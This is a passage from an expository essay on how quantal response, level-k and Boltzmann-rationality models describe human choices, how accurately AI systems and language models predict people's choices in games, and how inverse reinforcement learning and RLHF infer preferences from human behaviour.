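Row players responded strongly to their own payoff. Noise produces such a response because it shifts both players away from the Nash equilibrium. Suppose they start there in the 320-cent version. Column's two options pay the same, so a noisy Column has no reason to choose Right seven times out of eight and drifts toward choosing each side half the time. When Column chooses Left half the time, Top pays Row 180 cents on average and Bottom pays 60, so Row moves toward Top. Right then pays Column more than Left, so Column starts to favour it, which reduces Row's advantage from Top.

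The process settles with Row choosing Top 85 percent of the time and Column choosing Left 30 percent of the time. Top then pays Row about 57 cents more than Bottom, and at a precision of 3 per dollar, that gap produces the 85 percent. Column doesn't reach the Nash figure because the mistake of choosing Left costs only 28 cents on average.

The logit equilibrium predicts the direction of the effect but underestimates its size. If both players have the same precision, no value of λ puts the share of Top choices above about 85 percent in the 320-cent version or below about 35 percent in the 44-cent version. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, explain data from several games of this kind very well by adding risk aversion to quantal response. But risk aversion would make a gamble on 320 cents less attractive, so it can't explain why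 96 percent of Row players chose Top.

Level-k does better here. A level-1 Row player, who expects Column to choose at random, expects an average of 180 cents from Top and 60 from Bottom, so always picks Top. In the 44-cent version, the same player expects 42 cents from Top and 60 from Bottom, so always picks Bottom. A level-2 Column player foresees this and chooses Right in the first case and Left in the second. These predictions are close to what people did, although they require most Column players to think at least two steps ahead, since a level-1 Column player is indifferent. It makes sense that level-k would do better than quantal response equilibrium in games people play only once, because quantal response equilibrium assumes that players already know how others tend to play, and they have had no chance to learn this.

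*Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, studies players who respond noisily to payoffs and also underestimate how reliably others respond to them.

### Can quantal response fit anything?

Giving each role its own precision makes the equilibrium fit the 320-cent version perfectly. Values of about 28 per dollar for Row and 4.5 for Column yield 96 percent Top and 16 percent Left. But nothing about the people in the two roles suggests that one group should be six times as precise as the other, so we learn little from the perfect fit.

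Haile and colleagues proved that if researchers may choose any error distributions with an average of zero, quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in any single game with finitely many options, provided that every option has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the errors must be independent across options, or must have the same distribution for each option, but not if both requirements apply.

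Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's 2005 paper uses a single choice to show how assumptions about a person's errors can be chosen to fit any result. Option 1 pays 1 and option 2 pays 2. Suppose the person always values option 2 correctly, but overrates option 1 by 2 in 90 percent of cases and underrates it by 18 in the rest, so her errors average zero. She then sees option 1 as worth 3 in 90 percent of cases, and picks the worse option each time. Replacing the 90 percent with another number would fit any other result.

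Haile and colleagues argued that a close fit in one game is uninformative unless the researcher has restricted the errors beforehand. They were not arguing against the theory. Researchers nearly always restrict the errors, by assuming the logit rule with a single precision. Even then, a game may be a weak test of the rule. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always yields a lower payoff than defecting, and a logit equilibrium can produce any cooperation rate below 50 percent.

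Goeree and colleagues replied to an early draft of the criticism by defining a regular quantal response equilibrium. They dropped the errors and placed four conditions directly on choices:

- Every option has some chance of being chosen.
- Small changes in payoffs never make choice probabilities jump.
- If an option's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, people choose it more often.
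- Within a game, people choose options with higher expected payoffs more often than options with lower ones.

These conditions don't depend on the logit rule or any other formula, yet they exclude most possible results. In the 320-cent game, they require players to choose Top at least 50 percent of the time and Left between 12.5 and 50 percent of the time. These ranges cover less than a fifth of all combinations, and the observed choices fall within them. Goeree and colleagues also proved that in matching pennies games of this form, raising Row's payoff for Top and Left must make Top more common and Left less common. Across Goeree and Holt's three versions, Top rose from 8 to 48 to 96 percent while Left fell from 80 to 48 to 16 percent. Quantal response could have failed this test, but passing it doesn't favour the theory over level-k, which predicts the same changes.

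Haile and colleagues recommend a harder test, which is to hold the errors fixed while the game changes. The results so far are mixed. The price experiment succeeds, and Goeree and colleagues' 2018 introduction gives another example, in which a precision of 0.4 comes close to the observed choices in both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. But Goeree and colleagues also warn that there is no general reason to expect a precision from one experiment to work in another with different people and payments. Haile and colleagues cite several studies in which one error distribution did poorly across games, or in which the best-fitting precision changed as players gained experience. An AI would therefore have to estimate the precision, λ, for each kind of situation, as it would for levels of reasoning.

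### Boltzmann rationality and what it leaves out

AI researchers call the logit rule Boltzmann rationality, and they usually write β for precision and call it the rationality coefficient. In a typical version, from Tian, Sun and Tomizuka's *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020), the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the value of taking the action now, including the rewards it makes possible later. This value replaces the expected payoff in the economists' formula, which is otherwise unchanged. AI papers often apply the rule to one person acting alone, in which case no equilibrium is needed because there are no beliefs about other players to keep consistent.

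The logit rule treats mistakes as random noise around the best option, but many human errors are systematic. The ticket shopper, for example, overlooked a fee that appeared late in the purchase and bought from seller A for $65 instead of from seller B for $58. Suppose that 90 of 100 shoppers do the same. If an AI applies the logit rule to the full prices, it will predict that at least half of them buy from B, whatever the precision λ, because B is cheaper. The best fit is therefore λ = 0, so the AI would conclude that shoppers choose tickets at random. It would expect them to do so even between a $10 ticket and a $100 ticket with no hidden fees.

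The rule works much better if the AI applies it to the prices that shoppers notice, $50 and $58. A precision of about 0.27 per dollar then accounts for the 90 percent. If seller A had to show the fee first, B would look $7 cheaper, and the same precision predicts that A's share would fall to about 13 percent. The model that uses full prices predicts 50 percent both before and after the change.

| Prices in the formula | Best-fitting λ | A's predicted share, fee shown late | A's predicted share, fee shown first |
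|---|---|---|---|
| Full prices ($65 and $58) | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Prices noticed ($50 and $58 if the fee comes late) | 0.27 per dollar | 90% | 13% |

Tian and colleagues treat attitudes to risk in the same way. They first calculate the value of each action with cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give small probabilities too much weight. They then put that distorted value into the Boltzmann formula, so prospect theory describes the bias and β describes the remaining noise. But prospect theory does not cover fees on a payment page. A designer would have to discover the shopper's oversight, or train a system on data that reveal it, before the formula could account for it.

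## How accurately do AI systems predict human choices?

A model of human choice is useful to an AI only if it predicts choices that were not used to build it. Most of the experiments described so far compared theories with choices that researchers had already collected, and a flexible theory can match those choices by fitting random variation in them. In a stricter test, researchers set some games aside, fit the theory to the rest, and score its predictions only on the games they set aside.

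### Theories tested on new games

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, ran such a test on ten published sets of experiments containing 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. They divided the games into ten parts, fitted each theory to nine parts and scored it on the tenth, using each part once for scoring. They repeated the whole procedure ten times with different divisions.

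The score was likelihood, the probability that a theory gives to the choices people actually made. If 70 of 100 people choose A over B, a theory that gives A a probability of 70 percent scores better than one that gives it 90 percent. A theory that is certain of A scores zero, because it treats the other 30 choices as impossible. In 82 percent of the games, some people made choices that never occur in any equilibrium, so Nash equilibrium would have scored zero on them. Wright and Leyton-Brown avoided this by assuming that players sometimes choose at random. Even so, Nash equilibrium did worse than every behavioural theory on all but two of the data sets.

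Quantal level-k, which combines limited reasoning with noisy choice, made the best predictions on the pooled data, and some other theory significantly beat it on only four of the ten separate data sets. In this theory, a level-1 player responds by the logit rule to an opponent who picks at random. A level-2 player responds by the same rule to noisy level-1 players, although she may misjudge how noisy they are. Quantal response equilibrium, which includes noise but not levels of reasoning, beat level-k and cognitive hierarchy on roughly half of the data sets and lost to them on most of the others. Limited reasoning and a tendency to make mistakes that lose little therefore seem to be separate features of how people choose, and an AI that models only one will miss the other.

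The test also cast doubt on a default setting of the cognitive hierarchy model. Camerer and colleagues had suggested an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning for untested games, but Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate for the pooled data was between 0.51 and 0.59. The estimate is probably this low because the model assumes that players never make errors, so it has to attribute every careless choice to a level-0 player.

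The best-fitting parameters of quantal level-k made little economic sense, so Wright and Leyton-Brown built a simpler version, quantal cognitive hierarchy, which predicted even better. In a later paper, *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), they describe it as the best available predictor for games played once, but note that anyone who uses it must still decide first what a level-0 player does.

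The pool didn't include Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games, which are the best evidence that some people follow level-k exactly. Each player could choose from hundreds of guesses, so the calculations would have taken too long.

### Networks trained on thousands of games

A developer who doesn't want to choose between theories can train a neural network directly on human choices. Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown used deep learning to predict how people play games in 2016. The main obstacle is a lack of data, since a network with thousands of adjustable numbers can't learn much from 142 games.

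For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) generated 2,416 two-player games with two options per player, and recorded 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in the United States. Each person played 20 games online, against a new opponent each time and without learning the results. The neural network took a game's eight payoffs as input and predicted the share of people who would choose the first option. It had no built-in assumptions about levels of reasoning, noise or equilibrium.

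Zhu and colleagues scored the other models on a scale they call completeness, where a model that predicts a 50–50 split in every game scores 0 and the network scores 100. The table also gives each model's typical error, the square root of its mean squared error on games that weren't used to fit the model.

| Model | Typical error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 split in every game | 30 points | 0% |
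| Nash equilibrium | 40 points | 24% |
| Level-1 with noise and risk aversion | 15 points | 82% |
| Best theory with fixed parameters | 13 points | 86.5% |
| Level-k with parameters set by networks | 10 points | 97% |
| Neural network | 9 points | 100% |

Nash equilibrium had a larger typical error than predicting an even split for every game, because its predictions are often certain and wrong. Its 24 percent comes only from a second measure, which gives credit for getting the pattern across games partly right. The network's error of 9 points is not far above the 6 or 7 points that even a perfect model would be off by, given the chance variation in a sample of about 39 people per game.

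The best theory with fixed parameters was a version of level-k with noise, risk aversion and the possibility that players misjudge how noisy their opponents are. Quantal response equilibrium with the same additions did almost as well, scoring 86 percent. In games this small, it makes little difference to the score of a model with these features whether it assumes that players reason in steps or reach an equilibrium.

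To find what the fixed theories had missed, Zhu and colleagues then kept the level-k formula but used small networks to set its parameters separately for each game, which raised completeness to 97 percent. A version in which everyone is level-2 and only the noise varies reached 96 percent, so most of the fixed theories' shortfall came from treating people as equally reliable in every game. People choose less reliably in games that take more steps to solve or have more variable payoffs, and more reliably when one equilibrium gives both players the most they could get. In the previous experiments, a precision estimated in one game often failed in another, whereas here a network estimated it for each game from the payoffs alone.

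The finding held up on 500 new games with 1,008 new people. The level-k formula, with its parameters set by the network, explained 91 percent of the variation in choices, compared with 81 percent for the best fixed theory and 26 percent for Nash equilibrium. People took slightly longer on the games that Zhu and colleagues had classed as complex and were slightly less sure of their answers to them, although both correlations were below 0.25.

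These new games were only slightly unfamiliar, because the same procedure generated them and players could win at most 50 cents. A network built to read eight payoffs can't take a game with a third option as input, whereas quantal level-k applies to games of any size. A developer facing a new kind of situation may therefore have to use quantal level-k, even though the network predicts choices better in games like those it was trained on.

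Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this limit with Centaur, a language model that can read a description of any task in words. In *Centaur*, they present it as a foundation model of human cognition, meaning one general system for many kinds of experiment. According to a critique, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), they made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of psychological experiments. The critique says Centaur does remarkably well on its makers' own benchmark for predicting behaviour, but disputes their suggestion that this success indicates a similarity to the mechanisms of human thought.

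That dispute matters in practice. If Centaur predicts choices well but relies on different factors than people do, like the model that treated the effect of a hidden fee as brand loyalty, it will make errors when a task changes in a way that affects people's choices but not its predictions, or the reverse. Good results on choices from Psych-101 can't rule this out, so a developer who plans to use such a model on a shopping page needs to test it on shopping pages.

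### What language models expect of people

Most language models have not been trained on psychological experiments, as Centaur was. Liu and colleagues measured the assumptions about people that such models pick up anyway. They gave five models, all from 2024 or slightly earlier, 9,831 choices between gambles from a large experiment and asked which option a person would choose.

When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices between gambles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value, the average payout of each gamble, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. For example, if someone can have $7 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $10, GPT-4o would usually predict that they take the gamble because it is worth $8 on average, but many people would prefer the certain $7. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's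 choices, and the best of the five models reached only 0.64.

When GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, its predictions became less rational but also less like people's choices. Their correlation with expected value fell to 0.28, and their correlation with people's choices fell to 0.48. GPT-4-Turbo, a related model, sometimes seemed not to use the probabilities at all when it answered this way. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

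Step-by-step reasoning improved the correlation with people's choices for all four models that Liu and colleagues tested with and without it, but it also increased the mean squared error for three of them. This is probably because the models, when reasoning, gave the same answer to a problem every time in a trial on 1,000 of the problems, whereas different people facing the same gamble make different choices. A seller who relied on such predictions would wrongly expect every customer to take the better offer.

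Reversing the task, the second half of the study showed people and language models 47 choices made by someone else and had them judge how strongly each one suggested a liking for a particular item. Choosing one sweet over two others, for example, suggests a stronger liking than choosing it over one. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation with people's ranking of 0.97 when the items were sweets and 0.87 when they were electric shocks. People's rankings of the choices between sweets closely matched those that follow from assuming others choose almost rationally. So people also assume that others are more rational than they really are, and GPT-4o was closer to people's beliefs about each other than to their behaviour.

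Human approval is therefore a poor test of a model of human choices. A rater may find it natural that a customer will compare all the prices and choose the cheapest, because the rater makes the same assumption. Only a comparison with recorded choices would reveal the error. Liu and colleagues suggest that training text may contribute to the problem, since writers and editors remove mistakes before they publish.

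### Guessing too low, or guessing to win

In the guessing game, players who expect others to reason deeply choose low numbers. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 16 versions of the game, drawn from five earlier studies with human players. Each model answered every version 50 times. The instructions described the opponents, for example as first-year students or angry people, and told the model that it belonged to the same group and had the same skills and intelligence.

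The models nearly always guessed lower than people had. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* concludes that the models often play "too smart" and lose. Low guesses alone don't show this, because the best guess is also lower than the average. The table compares the models' average guesses with people's average and with two thirds of that average, roughly the number that would have won.

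| Opponents | People's average | Winning number | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various faculties | 36.7 | 24.5 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Audiences at game theory conferences | 19.0 | 12.7 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

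The models did badly at imitating the participants, and 13 of their 15 average guesses were too low. Their guesses were much better as attempts to win. Seven averages were above the winning number and eight were below it, and Claude's was within three points of it in two of the three games. Only Llama's average was below the winning number in every game. Averages can't show how often a model would have won, but these don't support a general claim that the models overestimated their opponents.

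The instructions partly cause the ambiguity. A model told that it is an ordinary first-year student might reasonably guess 29, as a typical student did, or 20, as a student who wanted to win should have. Researchers who want stand-ins for human subjects need the model to answer 29, while a company that wants its AI to compete with people needs it to answer 20. If a single prompt asks for both, they can't determine which ability a model lacks.

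All five models responded sensibly to the descriptions. For example, they guessed lower against conference audiences than against students, and lower against high scorers on a test of careful thinking than against low scorers. But their guesses also depended on wording. GPT-4o mini's average guess against the students of various faculties rose from 22 to 34 when Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the instructions with synonyms. When the researchers presented the game as a television show, Llama's average guess was exactly 0 in 10 of the 16 versions.

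Like many people, the models also missed that the lower number always wins when there are only two players. Two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so a player who picks 0 can't lose. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o check the models' explanations, and it found none that made this argument. In the original experiment with people, only 10 percent of students chose 0.

### More capable models

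Some evidence from 2024 and 2025 suggests that these errors do not shrink as language models improve. Alekseenko and colleagues gave the same games to Llama models of different sizes. Against the students of various faculties, the smallest model guessed 53 on average and the largest 18, while people had guessed 37. As model size increased, the guesses moved past those of people and toward the equilibrium. In a 2024 study that Zhang and Sarkar cite, Kader and Lee found that models trained for reasoning took about three steps in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games, compared with fewer than two for people.

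*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar turning point with games that were unlikely to be in any training data. More than 450 people judged how fair or how enjoyable board games would be before playing them. Most of the 121 games were newly invented variants of noughts and crosses. The fairness judgements of OpenAI's models became more like people's from GPT-4 through o1 to o3. GPT-5's judgements were less like people's than o3's, but closer to the mathematically correct answer.

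In games where Collins and colleagues could calculate the right answer, people's judgements explained 62 percent of the variation in that answer, o3's explained 71 percent and GPT-5's explained 82 percent. A system that works out the right answer can in principle also predict people's wrong answers, as a good teacher does, but Collins and colleagues found it harder to make GPT-5 imitate a novice than to make o3 reason like an expert.

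*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) proposes that people depart from the textbook solution to a well-known game because their powers of calculation are limited, and that a language model reproduces the solution because it was in its training data. This general explanation fits the guessing games and the gambles, but Teo's own survey of earlier work includes a counterexample. The textbook solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect, yet Brookins and DeBacker (2023) found that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people.

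Language models can therefore assume that people are more rational than they are, or kinder. Correcting a system for the first error might worsen its predictions in situations where it already makes the second. Teo also doubts that further training on human data will close the gap. That seems premature, since the same paper cites a 2025 study in which such training brought a model's answers 36 percent closer to the distribution of people's responses.

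### Working out an opponent from past play

The language models discussed so far had only a description of the people they were predicting. An AI that deals with someone repeatedly can also learn from that person's past actions.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested this with rock-paper-scissors in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. They had six language models from 2024 and early 2025 play against two simple programs, and compared the results with people's. The first program repeated its choice after a win, and after a loss switched to the choice that beats its last one. The second repeated its choice after a loss, and after a win switched to the choice that its last one beats.

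| Opponent | People's wins minus losses | Language models' wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| First program | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| Second program | +6.4 | –6.4 |

People found the second program easier to beat, but only one of the six models, Claude 3.7, finished ahead of it. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for reasoning, lost to it by 20 on average. Both programs follow fixed rules of about the same complexity, so the models probably had trouble noticing the pattern. A model that reasons well about a game from its rules may still be bad at learning from an opponent's habits.

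Zhang and Sarkar separated these two skills more directly in August 2026. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on four games in which every level of reasoning leads to a different move. Opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, so the correct reply took one to ten steps of reasoning. In one condition, the instructions described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model had to work out the depth and could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves.

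The table gives the range across the four models. The first game is a variant of the 11–20 game, and the second is a version in which five players sit in a ring. In the third, everybody pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins the prize. In the fourth, two players claim shares of a fixed total.

| Game | Correct when told the depth | Correct from past moves | Within one step, from past moves |
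|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 variant | 49–91% | 81–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring game | 41–87% | 55–66% | 56–71% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% | 78–90% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5–6% |

When the models were told a player's depth of reasoning, Sonnet scored lowest in every game because it often stopped one step short. The other three were right at least 71 percent of the time. When the models had to work from past moves instead, all four did well in the 11–20 variant, and Sonnet did better there than when it was told the depth. Their predictions were usually one step off in the auction and almost always far off in the demand game.

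The models rarely failed because of arithmetic errors. When Sonnet failed despite knowing the opponent's depth of reasoning, it had usually calculated each best response correctly but taken the wrong number of steps. In the trials based on past moves, all four models did better when their written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected of them. DeepSeek was right 21 percent of the time in those cases and 10 percent otherwise. This doesn't prove that mentioning those expectations helped, since the models may have done so more often in easier trials.

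The past moves came from simulated opponents who follow the quantal cognitive hierarchy, and the table's scores for past moves are from the least noisy setting. The models did worse with noisier opponents, which DeepSeek's scores of 21 and 10 percent evidently include. Real people are noisy, and few of them reason as far as level 9, so the models' failures at the shallowest levels matter more than their success at the deepest. When the opponent didn't reason at all and the models had only its past moves, they often predicted its next move correctly, then reasoned several steps too far and chose a poor reply. An AI that did this with a real customer could make a mistake even if its model of the customer was accurate.

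### People play differently against AI

A predictor trained on games between people can also fail when a person plays against an AI. Nagel's students and Zhu and colleagues' participants played against other people. Someone who knows the opponent is an AI may expect different moves and choose differently.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player guessing game in April 2024, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The target was two thirds of the average guess, and the prize was £3. The students' average guess was 29 against other students and 23 against the language models. The share of students who guessed 0 rose from 4 to 15 percent.

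Barak and Costa-Gomes asked the eleven students who guessed 0 against the language models why they chose it. Six thought the models would reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everybody could share the prize, although any other number would have worked equally well if everybody had chosen it.

Some of the change may have come from practice, since every student played against people first. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several other versions of the game before the one against two people. In those sessions, the gap between the averages was 4 points rather than 6 and was no longer statistically significant. Guesses of 0 still rose from 6 to 17 percent, but with only 54 students this could also be chance. The evidence that people expect more sophisticated play from AI is therefore suggestive, and it is stronger for the few who chose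 0 than for the rest.

The students who expected deep reasoning were wrong, because both language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, had guessed 50. The error didn't hurt these students, since any number below 50 wins against two guesses of 50. A student who guessed 0, for example, brought the average down to 33.3 and the target to 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. In a game that rewards matching the other player, such as the deer hunt, the same mistake could have left them worse off.

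An AI whose model of people was fitted to games between humans would have predicted an average guess of about 29 in both games, which was 6 points too high for the game against AI. More data of the same kind would have made it more confident without correcting the error. It would have needed records of people who knew they were facing an AI, and even those go out of date. The students were reacting to what they believed about chatbots in the spring of 2024, and people who have since seen an AI guess badly or well may choose differently.

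## Can an AI tell what people want from how they err?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers set the payoffs in shekels or dollars, so they could assume that players wanted more money and study only how well they pursued it. An AI that helps someone choose a flight or a job isn't given the payoffs. It has to infer what the person wants, usually from what the person does, and it can mistake an error for a preference.

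AI researchers call inferring a reward function from behaviour "inverse reinforcement learning", because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high reward. A review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), quotes two reasons Ng and Russell gave in 2000 for studying the problem: to model how humans and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a goal to pursue.

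### Working backwards from a choice

Suppose an AI sees the ticket shopper buy from seller A for $65 instead of from seller B for $58. Before the purchase, it thought she was equally likely to care only about price or to have a preference for A worth $15 to her. By Bayes' rule, the AI multiplies the initial probability of each goal by the chance that someone with that goal would make this purchase, then rescales the results to sum to 1. That chance has to come from a human model. The table uses the logit rule with a precision of 0.27 per dollar, as before.

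| | If she notices every fee | If she misses late fees |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying from A if she cares only about price | 13% | 90% |
| Chance of buying from A if she also likes A | 90% | 99.8% |
| Probability that she likes A, after one purchase | 88% | 53% |

An AI that assumes she notices every fee becomes 88 percent sure that she likes A, and more such purchases would make it surer. A $15 preference for A explains her behaviour well because it exactly matches the fee she missed. An assistant that accepted this explanation would send her to A whenever A's full price was less than $15 above B's. An AI that knows she misses late fees correctly learns very little from the purchase, because shoppers with either goal would nearly always have made it.

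*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) deliberately sets up a similar misreading. It simulates drivers with limited attention, then fits their routes with a model that assumes unlimited attention and can account for the routes by a bonus for crossing patches of ice.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the same calculation covers many kinds of behaviour. If a person chooses option *c* from a set of options, the probability of a reward function *R* becomes proportional to

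P(*R*) × exp(β*R*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β*R*(*c*′)),

where P(*R*) is its initial probability, β is the precision and the sum runs over every option *c*′ that the person could have chosen. When someone switches a robot off, for example, the options are to switch it off or to do nothing, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do.

The AI often has to guess what other options the person had and what they knew about them. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that medical records may leave out things a doctor could see at the time. A sensible treatment can then look like an error, which makes the inferred reward function misleading.

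### The human model in language-model training

Developers of language models use this inference on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then train a reward model to score answers in a way that fits these choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

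The scores come from the Bradley–Terry rule, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))],

where *r* is the score. This is the logit rule with two options and a precision of 1. If 73 percent of raters prefer A, its score is 1 point higher than B's, and if 90 percent do, it is 2.2 points higher. Direct preference optimization, a method that skips the separate reward model, relies on the same rule, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows. So an assistant trained by either method has a quantal response model of its raters built into its training, even if nobody on the team would describe it as a theory of human error.

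If 90 percent of raters overlook a confident falsehood in an answer, the answer still scores 2.2 points above an accurate rival. The score treats their oversight as a preference, just as the shopper's oversight was mistaken for a liking for seller A. Collecting more ratings makes the 90 percent estimate more precise but doesn't correct for the raters' mistake.

Disagreement among raters also distorts the scores. If 60 percent of raters firmly want short answers and 40 percent firmly want long ones, the rule gives short answers a lead of 0.4 points, the same as if every rater slightly preferred them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling many raters' comparisons therefore doesn't recover a neutral human preference. No set of scores can represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says this happens when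 different qualities decide different comparisons.

It can be unclear even what people are comparing. Researchers have usually assumed that a person shown two short clips of a robot prefers the one in which it collects more reward. By that standard, buying a lottery ticket was a good decision if the ticket won. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes instead that people judge clips by regret, which is how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best ones available. In a simulated grid world, this model predicted people's comparisons better than the reward assumption did, and robots trained with it behaved more as people wanted.

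### When a biased person is treated as merely noisy

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much harm the wrong human model does. They used simulated people because they needed to know each person's goals for certain, and finding out what a real person wants already requires a human model.

A perfectly rational simulated person plans with the Bellman equation,

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)].

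Here *V*(*s*) is the value of being in situation *s*, *a* is an action, and *s*′ is a situation that may follow. The person picks the action with the highest average total of the immediate reward *r* and the value of the next situation, discounted slightly by γ. Chan and colleagues created biases by changing one part of the equation at a time.

| Part of the equation | Altered version | Resulting bias |
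|---|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Better actions are likelier but not certain | Noise (Boltzmann rationality) |
| The probabilities P | Good outcomes seem likelier than they are | Optimism |
| The reward *r* | Losses count for more than equal gains | Loss aversion |
| The sum of present and future reward | The best moment counts most | Neglect of how long things last |
| The discount γ, or the number of steps considered | Later rewards count for little or nothing | Short-sightedness |

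The simulated people acted in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations each carried a reward that could take four values, which gives 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. An AI watched up to 30 actions and updated the probability of each candidate. Chan and colleagues scored it by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true candidate. An AI that learned nothing would consider all 64 equally likely and score 4.2. An AI that became almost sure of a wrong candidate and gave the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000 would score 6.9.

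An AI that treated people's systematic biases as random errors could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too many steps away for her to consider. The AI assumes that she weighed both and concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

An imperfect model of human bias still helped. In many cases, an AI that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed people's errors were random. An AI that correctly assumed people were short-sighted also did better even if it was wrong about how, for instance if it assumed they discounted the future steeply when they actually looked a fixed number of steps ahead.

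### What a short-sighted driver reveals

Chan and colleagues were surprised to find that when the AI knew a person's exact bias, it could learn more from 30 of that person's actions than from 30 by a perfectly rational person. For every bias except loss aversion, there was some strength at which this happened.

A simulated driver who merges between two cars illustrates this. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges and stays in lane whether she cares a lot or a little about speed, because she can see that trying to pass isn't worthwhile. If she plans only three steps ahead, she merges unless she cares enough about speed, in which case she starts to overtake the car in front by going off the road. Her mistake therefore reveals how much she cares about speed.

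| Steps the driver plans ahead | AI's log loss with four candidate reward functions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 1.38 |

With four equally likely candidates, an AI that knows nothing scores 1.39. The AI scored close to that for the most far-sighted driver, so it learned almost nothing from that driver. It scored 0.69 for the most short-sighted driver, the same as if it had narrowed the four candidates down to two.

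Ordinary noise can be informative for the same reason. If someone picks chocolate over vanilla 73 percent of the time, an AI that knows how closely her choices track her preferences can work out how much she prefers chocolate. If she always picked chocolate, the AI could tell only that she prefers it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves a similar result for people who are still finding out what they like. If all an AI knows is that a person's mistakes become negligible over time, it can learn which option is best for her, but no method is guaranteed to find out how much better it is.

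These results show what an AI could learn if it already had the right human model. Chan and colleagues told their AI which bias each person had, but real people have mixtures of biases, some of which nobody has identified.

### What adjusting the precision repairs

A simpler remedy is to keep the logit rule and estimate its precision from data, instead of setting it to 1 as many AI papers do. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tried this in simulated navigation tasks. They first gave each simulated person four known goals and fitted the precision to the resulting behaviour. An AI then used that precision to infer which of 1,000 candidate goals the person was pursuing.

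The fitted precision improved the inference for short-sighted people and for people who cared mostly about the best moment, although the AI often still did much worse than one that knew the true bias. It didn't improve the inference for optimists. The best-fitting precision for an optimist changed from goal to goal, and when the optimism was extreme, the logit rule didn't fit for any goal. The inference could also fail when the rule fitted well. With extremely short-sighted people, so many candidate goals explained their behaviour equally well that the AI couldn't find the right one.

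Ghosal and colleagues also found that underestimating precision is safer than overestimating it. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options, losing 2 units of reward. If the AI assumes a precision of 1, this mistake has a 12 percent probability under the true reward function. If it assumes a precision of 5, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake would lead the AI to nearly rule out the true reward function.

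*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seems to disagree, since it treats a wrong precision as harmless when a person's choices really do follow the logit model. The error only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant, which leaves their order unchanged. But this requires the AI to be able to scale the rewards freely, and Ghosal and colleagues' AI had a fixed list of candidate rewards and few observations.

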